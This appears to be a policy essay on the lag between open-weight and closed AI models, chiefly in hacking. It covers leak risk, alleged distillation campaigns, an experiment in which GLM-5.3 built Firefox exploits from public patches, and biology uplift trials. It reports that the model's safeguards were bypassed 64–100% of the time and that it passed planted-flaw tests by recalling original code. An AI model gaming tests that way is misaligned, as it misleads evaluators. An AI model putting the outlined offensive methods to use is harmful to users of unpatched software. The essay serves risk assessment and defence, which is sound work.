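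In both estimates, a statistical tie counts as catching up. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag in May would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 20 April, scored 151.6. That was above the score of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old.

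Epoch gives two more reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving their scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

### The lag in hacking

A general index is a poor guide to any particular danger, so in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability separately. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

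It first gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

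AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Its main example, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a company with about 20 computers. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

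From these results, AISI concluded that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range covers only the best open-weight results. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was released.

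The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other companies that host the open-weight models may charge more or less. Still, an attacker could make dozens of attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly compensates for using a weaker model.

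AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks also have no staff or software defending them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against applying the result to other capabilities.

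The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar result for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The model's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Fable 5 was then 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol a week old (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this powerful until early 2027. On a broader index, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8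 and GPT-5.5, which were seven weeks to three months old.

The lag was much longer on some other abilities. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark on which some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did not do this with any of them.

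On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed every step in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. A model that usually stops partway can still occasionally finish, and an attacker may need only one success.

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at turning flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's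 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

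In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a longer lag than Anthropic's researchers do. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two estimates are compatible, because a model can gain one striking ability before it matches an older model across a range of tests.

### How a capability spreads without a leak

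GLM-5.3 acquired abilities similar to Mythos Preview's without anyone needing to steal Mythos Preview's weights. Falling training costs help developers who are behind catch up, but they still need to know what to train for and how.

When one company succeeds, others learn that the goal is achievable, even if they don't learn how. Until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, companies could not be sure that existing methods were enough to produce a model that could build complete attacks on its own. The announcement removed much of this doubt and gave rivals a reason to spend money on the same goal.

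Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every model tested on CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks, scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of the attacks in early 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so by July. This timing is consistent with Moonshot having learned from its rivals' success, but it may have been working towards the same result all along.

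When a developer publishes its methods, others can use them to build the same capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, but kept most details of the training secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released the weights of a reasoning model called R1, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Other developers could then start from both the training method and the weights.

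A developer trying to catch up may not need to train a new model from scratch. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another well-equipped group could in principle have tried similar training without Z.AI's help.

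Distillation lets a developer that is behind train its model on a stronger model's answers. These answers are especially useful if they include the reasoning, because the weaker model can learn a method that it might otherwise need many failed attempts to discover.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called the practice "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

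The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the details the agencies gave about each company. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against four families of American models since late 2024. They say Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where the requests came from. In some requests, they asked a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, because American companies often hide that reasoning. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way.

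They accept that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, but object to the scale and the deception. They believe the campaigns went ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", but do not accuse the government of directing them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

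If distillation explains most of the catch-up, American developers could lengthen the lag by protecting their models' outputs. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, makes a weaker claim, calling theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

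Kimi K3's uneven results offer some support for the agencies' account. The model was much weaker at attacking software than at other tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with such attacks, so a company that relied on copying those models' answers would have had fewer answers about attacks to copy. But a company that had spent less effort on hacking would have had the same uneven results.

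The timing also limits how much Kimi K3 could have gained from Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 appeared, and disabled it for nearly three weeks of that time. Fable 5's answers might have improved Kimi K3 in the final stage of training, but they can't explain most of its abilities. The other 17 models could have contributed far more.

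GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. Very few organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and Z.AI says the improvement came from training in artificial environments. Z.AI could have used answers from GPT-5.5, another strong hacking model, to help build those environments, so both its account and the agencies' account could be true. Distillation probably shortened the lag considerably, but nobody outside these companies can yet say by how many months.

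### Whether the usual lag applies to the next leak

Open-weight models can take much more or less than the average four months to match a new capability. By Epoch AI's method, an open-weight model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, and closed models did not regain the lead until OpenAI released o1-mini. The October average excludes capability levels that open-weight models had not yet reached, so it would not have counted a lead that was still growing.

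AISI found that open-weight models had kept up with rapid progress until February 2026, but warns that this does not predict whether they will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 has since matched at least part of what Mythos Preview could do, after about the usual delay. This is encouraging evidence for the view that releases only bring forward capabilities that others would have reached anyway, but it is one case, and GLM-5.3 remains less reliable than the best closed models.

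The same lag may also mean a larger difference in ability than before. The highest score on Epoch's general index rose from 153.5 in November 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), an average rise of more than 2 points a month since April. If the scores are comparable, a leak that gives attackers access four months early now increases their capability by about twice as much as it would have a year ago.

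The measured lag does not show how long others would have taken without leaks or releases, because earlier ones helped to shorten it. Stanford researchers built Alpaca on LLaMA within weeks of Meta's announcement, and many developers have since learned from published models such as R1. Meta published Llama 2 after it had lost control of LLaMA, which may have made the decision easier. The lag also reflects the fact that companies publish their methods and sell access to models that others can distil.

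If a developer's rivals will keep publishing whatever it does, the measured lag is a reasonable estimate of how much time it would gain by withholding a model. But the lag is a poor estimate of how much time developers could gain if they all withheld their models. Ten companies could each correctly argue that their own release brought a capability forward by only a few months, even though the ten releases together brought it forward by years.

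### Why a leak matters more when the lag is long

Suppose defenders need six months to prepare for a new capability and start on the day a closed model first demonstrates it, while attackers get it only when the weights of a model that has it become public. If the closed model's weights don't leak and open-weight models take at least six months to catch up, defenders will be ready by the time attackers get the capability. A leak on the first day would give attackers six months of unprotected targets, however long open-weight models would have taken to catch up.

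| Usual lag | Unprotected months without a leak | Unprotected months with a leak on the first day | Months added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 months | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A leak adds a period of danger as long as the lag before others would have had the same capability or the time defenders need to prepare, whichever is shorter. If the lag is one month, defenders would have been unprepared anyway, and guarding the model more carefully would have gained them little time. If the lag is a year, the leak creates a period of danger that would not otherwise have existed. If defenders need several years, as they may for some biological threats, every extra month of lag makes a leak worse.

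Long lags are also most likely for the models that developers guard most closely. If a company keeps a model entirely secret, its rivals can't train their own models on its answers, have no published method to follow and may not even know that the capability exists, so they must discover more for themselves. Someone who steals a secret model may therefore gain much more time than the average lag behind public models suggests.

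Mythos Preview falls between these cases because Anthropic announced it but restricted access. If the Discord group had obtained its weights on launch day, attackers could have had a model of this kind about five months before GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted organisations used early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A leak in April would have let attackers search for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. A leak in late August would have given them such a model only a few weeks early.

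## What followed when strong hacking models became downloadable

In April 2026, Anthropic and several commentators warned that attackers could do serious harm if they got a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. At the end of August, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks without human help. The months since then are a rough natural experiment on what happens when anyone can download such a model.

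*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the April warnings. Anthropic wrote that abilities like Mythos's would soon spread and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in almost all the world's software. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes mostly about open-weight models, thinks the first two warnings were exaggerated and the third was more reasonable.

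### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

Z.AI treated its own model as dangerous. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had already tried the model on real software. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

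Other testers confirmed much of this. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned software flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne. The two weeks of extra safety work achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading closed models, a shorter lag than Barry found.

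GLM-5.3 did worse at long attacks with many dependent steps. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, and in those it broke into one application, used that access to reach internal services, and coordinated its work across several machines (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

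Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. Its testers had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which it had probably seen in training. This is a serious problem for tests with planted flaws, because a model that remembers the original code can look for what changed. Recall matters much less for finding real flaws, because the remembered code already contains them.

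GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack, the ability that worried people most in April. Lambert's claim that it had reached the level of Mythos "by all measures" is too strong.

### Lambert's claim and the October disclosures

In early October, just over a month after Z.AI published the weights, Lambert argued in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that little had visibly changed since the release and that the April warnings therefore seemed wrong. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a leak would have caused clearly more attacks and been bad for society, but thought it would have accelerated existing trends rather than suddenly raised the level of risk.

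Lambert said his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would soon cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a scale not seen before AI. But neither he nor the people he quoted said how much harm would have to occur, or by what date, for the prediction to count as correct.

Later that month, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". They included one known as PHP2Shell and another involving GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were strained. On 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open-weight models (programme notes for Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*).

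Five days later, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by the October post but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and now expected an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the AI safety writers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. His main point changed little. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products, though this could change.

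News of a theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke while Lambert was writing. He was reluctant to count it as evidence about downloadable hacking models, since criminals were robbing such exchanges long before they had capable AI. Later reports support his caution. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record, and Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

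### Attacks on six versions of Firefox

The best public evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do for an attacker comes from an Epoch AI experiment on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a repair (a patch) and its arrival on users' computers. The browser Firefox is open source, so its maker, Mozilla, publishes repairs in its code before shipping them to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes security repairs as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. Someone who compares the old and new code may still be able to work out the flaw and attack people who have the old version.

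Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day Mozilla released that version. They told it to look for repairs that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help, so it had to recognise which code changes were security repairs, choose a flaw and plan the attack.

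The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The visitor would not have to click on or download anything. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the login cookies that keep people signed in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one case, it found a fix for a memory error and used the error to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it away from the file. It then diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that did not work and added stages until the attack succeeded. Ament and colleagues behaved as a real attacker would, except that they described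 the task as a security exercise, and no company that hosted the model interfered.

The six successes were not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The $1,000 price also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including a realistic offline test environment that a criminal might not need. It spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed to break in, though Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

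An attacker with a working attack on Firefox still has a lot to do. Lambert points out that somebody has to bring Firefox users to the page. The attacker must also avoid detection and use the stolen passwords or cookies before the victims or the websites cancel them. But criminals can pay others to help with some of this. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes an underground economy in which people sell access to networks, handle payments and trade hacking tools. He expects the larger change to come from models that help with many of these tasks at once.

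Building the attack used to be the slowest step, and defenders relied on this. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 25 flaws by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's model Mythos Preview the fixes for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs from websites. The median fix had reached users 19 days after publication. Mythos Preview built its first working attack in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours, while no other Anthropic model they tried built more than two.

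They then repeated the test on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft keeps that source code secret, so Mythos Preview could only compare finished programs. It built eight complete attacks at an average cost of about $2,000. In its notices, Microsoft had described 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of them. Organisations that use Microsoft's automatic update service typically take seven days to offer a repair to 90% of their devices, and only force a restart on day 11.

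The Firefox experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. Mythos Preview knew which repair to study and worked on one component in isolation, while GLM-5.3 had to choose its own target and exploit a complete browser, though it had much more time. Even so, an ability that Anthropic had restricted in June was in a downloadable model by the autumn. Mozilla and Google have both moved to weekly updates, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They recommend that developers keep repairs private until they can ship them. They do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

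### What the record can show

Defenders had more time to prepare for the release of GLM-5.3 than they would have had in the accident Lambert imagined. A leak of Mythos in April would have caught nearly everybody unprepared. By late August, Anthropic's partners had been searching for flaws for almost five months and had found more than 10,000. The Five Eyes agencies had issued their public warning in June, as Uren reported, and Z.AI gave another two weeks' notice. If the autumn had passed without any trouble, it might have been because a model like Mythos was never very dangerous, or because the delay gave defenders enough time to prepare.

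Researchers could narrow this down by running GLM-5.3 on the versions of programs that people were using in April, before the partners repaired them, and counting how many of the 10,000 flaws it can find and exploit. If it can exploit hundreds of serious ones, an April leak would have let attackers use many flaws that had mostly been repaired by August. If it can exploit only a few, Lambert's claim becomes much more plausible.

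It is also rarely possible to tell from an attack which model helped build it. When criminals misuse a closed model, the developer has records of their requests and can publish what it finds. Saxe mentions two such reports by Anthropic, including one on an espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. Criminals who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines leave no such records with Z.AI or anyone else. The public record will therefore contain more cases involving closed models even if most attackers prefer open-weight ones. For the same reason, the lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that attackers don't use it.

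The wave of disclosures in October is just as ambiguous. Defenders disclose the flaws they find, and they have been using the same kinds of tools as attackers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that AI covers one important class of flaws much more thoroughly than older methods. These flaws let an attacker escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages, but they do no harm until the attacker combines them with another flaw. A count of disclosed flaws therefore mixes dangerous flaws with nearly harmless ones, and attackers' discoveries with defenders'. Lambert's best guess is that the October wave mostly reflects more people working to patch the internet.

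In July, before GLM-5.3 came out, Saxe gave general reasons to expect defenders to win in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, which lets them check it before release. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into any organisation they chose, so they have less to gain from AI. For several years, criminals have also had AI that writes convincing fraudulent messages, and it has not transformed what they do. In a small example of defence with an open-weight model, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, considers that conclusion overstated.

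Saxe's two essays contradict each other less than their titles suggest, since one is about what defenders could do if they adopted the best models quickly and the other is about what attackers can already do in private. The optimistic case is weakest in assuming that defenders will act quickly. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, a system from 2001, because nobody has updated another program on it, which depends on something older than the iPhone. To update such a machine, its owner needs approvals, a budget and somebody willing to risk breaking it, while an attacker only needs to run a program. Even if defenders have most of the world's computing power, very little of it belongs to the people responsible for that computer. Ellis offers the example as an illustration and has no data on how common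 such machines are.

Some evidence would clearly support a step change. Police might seize a criminal group's servers and find GLM-5.3 on them with a history of successful attacks. Groups with no record of technical skill might start using flaws nobody else knew about. Attackers might begin to exploit most serious flaws within a day of a patch being released, across many unrelated products. Losses might also rise far above their previous trend and include long power or water outages.

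If Lambert is right, disclosures should rise for a while and then fall as the older flaws run out. Newer models should find fewer serious flaws in programs that earlier models have already checked, and most break-ins should still begin with stolen passwords or fraudulent messages. Losses could grow considerably without refuting him, as long as they grew roughly as they did before 2026. None of this evidence can appear within two months of a release, so Lambert's first post was premature, as was the widespread conclusion in October that the April warnings had come true.

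### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an earlier restricted hacking tool that became public, and the damage is well documented. The US National Security Agency wrote it to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had obtained the agency's tools, put EternalBlue on the internet.

The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 59 days after the repair and four weeks after the leak. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It spread on its own between unrepaired computers and reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. By one estimate, the attack caused $4 billion in losses worldwide.

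NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had hidden the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected, so one unpatched machine could let it take over patched ones on the same network. It halted work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

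Both attacks came after a free patch was available, and many computers remained exposed for years. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. In May 2019, two years after the first attack, internet scans suggested that up to 1.7 million computers were still vulnerable.

The dates also matter for Lambert's argument. When he wrote that little had changed, GLM-5.3 had been out for about as long as the time between the EternalBlue leak and WannaCry. NotPetya, which did more damage, came more than six weeks after WannaCry. But EternalBlue was a finished weapon that spread by itself, so attackers had less work to do than they would with a model.

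### Why a leaked model keeps its value longer

A leaked attack program like EternalBlue exploits particular flaws, so it loses value as people patch their computers. A leaked model can find new flaws after the old ones are patched, so its value depends on how many flaws remain in the world's software rather than on how quickly people install any one patch.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a leaked attack program works on a million computers. The owners of 5% of them never install the fix. Of the other 95%, half of those still exposed are fixed each month. Suppose also that a leaked model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders using a similar model find and fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. The last column assumes that programmers also introduce five new flaws of this kind every month.

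| Months after the leak | Computers exposed to the attack program | Flaws the model can find, if nobody writes new ones | Flaws the model can find, with five new ones a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 169,000 | 73 | 86 |
| 6 | 65,000 | 53 | 77 |
| 12 | 50,000 | 28 | 64 |
| 24 | 50,000 | 8 | 54 |

The attack program loses over 90% of its targets within six months, and after that only neglected computers are left. The model loses about a quarter of the flaws it can exploit in the same period if programmers keep adding new ones. The number never falls below 50, because at that point defenders repair five flaws a month and programmers add five. Defenders can lower this minimum by checking new code before release, as Saxe proposes. If they caught four of every five new flaws, the minimum would fall to 10.

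The table leaves out how repairs can help attackers who use the model. The Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 can use a published repair to attack people who have not yet installed it. A flood of repairs like the one in October makes software safer for people who update at once, but it also gives anyone with such a model more flaws to exploit on computers that have not been updated. Repairs for the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found would have the same effect wherever owners are slow to install them.

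In the long run, defenders have an advantage because the leaked weights stay the same unless somebody retrains them, while defenders can move on to stronger models and find every vulnerability the leaked one could have found. A model like GLM-5.3 should then become nearly useless against software whose makers check it regularly and whose users receive updates within days. Industrial control systems, medical devices and household gadgets are often slow or difficult to update, as Xiao and colleagues note, for instance because owners can stop them only at set times or because the manufacturer controls their software. Their owners could remain exposed to GLM-5.3 for much longer, unless they replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

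## Dangerous knowledge in biology and how fast defences can follow

Software makers can often fix a flaw and get the fix to most users within weeks. Protection against a new disease usually takes much longer, because researchers have to identify the disease before they can develop a vaccine, test it on volunteers and manufacture it in quantity. A permanently released AI model that helped people make dangerous pathogens could therefore stay dangerous for years. Whether any released model has created this danger depends on how much models help people with biology.

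By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the research group METR (2026). This shows what the model knows, but a beginner may be unable to use that knowledge. Researchers test whether beginners can use it through controlled uplift trials, which compare people given AI models with a control group that has only the ordinary internet.

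### Trials of written planning

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on paper or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone, so the novices were not using them to their full potential. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

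The trial was smaller than its total of 57 participants suggests. Only ten answered the written questions, switching between working with and without AI, while the other 47 mostly did one computer task each. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online.

A much larger trial found no such effect on complete plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. Most of the researchers work or worked at Amazon, which supplied an unreleased model. The 139 participants assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. One group planned with the model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third began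 with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. At least four experts rated each plan without knowing whether a model had helped.

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material only if some rating improved by at least a tenth of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant. Both plans written with the model and plans revised with it had to meet this standard. Only the radiological plans did, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. A model could help somewhat and still fail such a strict test. But the result suggests that a person can get many more biology questions right without producing a much better plan, perhaps because a plan fails if any of its steps does.

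The newest trial accompanied the November 2026 release of Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a science education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a past pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert gave nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users a score of zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi K3 users, but one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

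Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish this because nobody in it worked without AI. It can only compare the two models, and only very roughly, with ten people in each group. The score of 56 may have been luck or unusual talent, but it also shows why averages can mislead here. If thousands of people have a model, the few who do best with it matter more than the typical user.

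### Trials of laboratory work

A written plan can't show whether its author could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so the trial is a better guide to what someone with a leaked model could do.

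Participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they used only a harmless virus. They had a list of goals and a stockroom but no instructions or teacher, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.059). It also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made no difference, slightly lowered the chance of success, or more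 than doubled it.

The uncertainty is large because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

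The two kinds of trial are less reassuring than they first appear. AI helped far more with questions than with laboratory work, which suggests that hands-on skill is the main barrier. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which takes the sort of skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Both groups had more trouble assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right materials beforehand, and the models often recommended the wrong ones.

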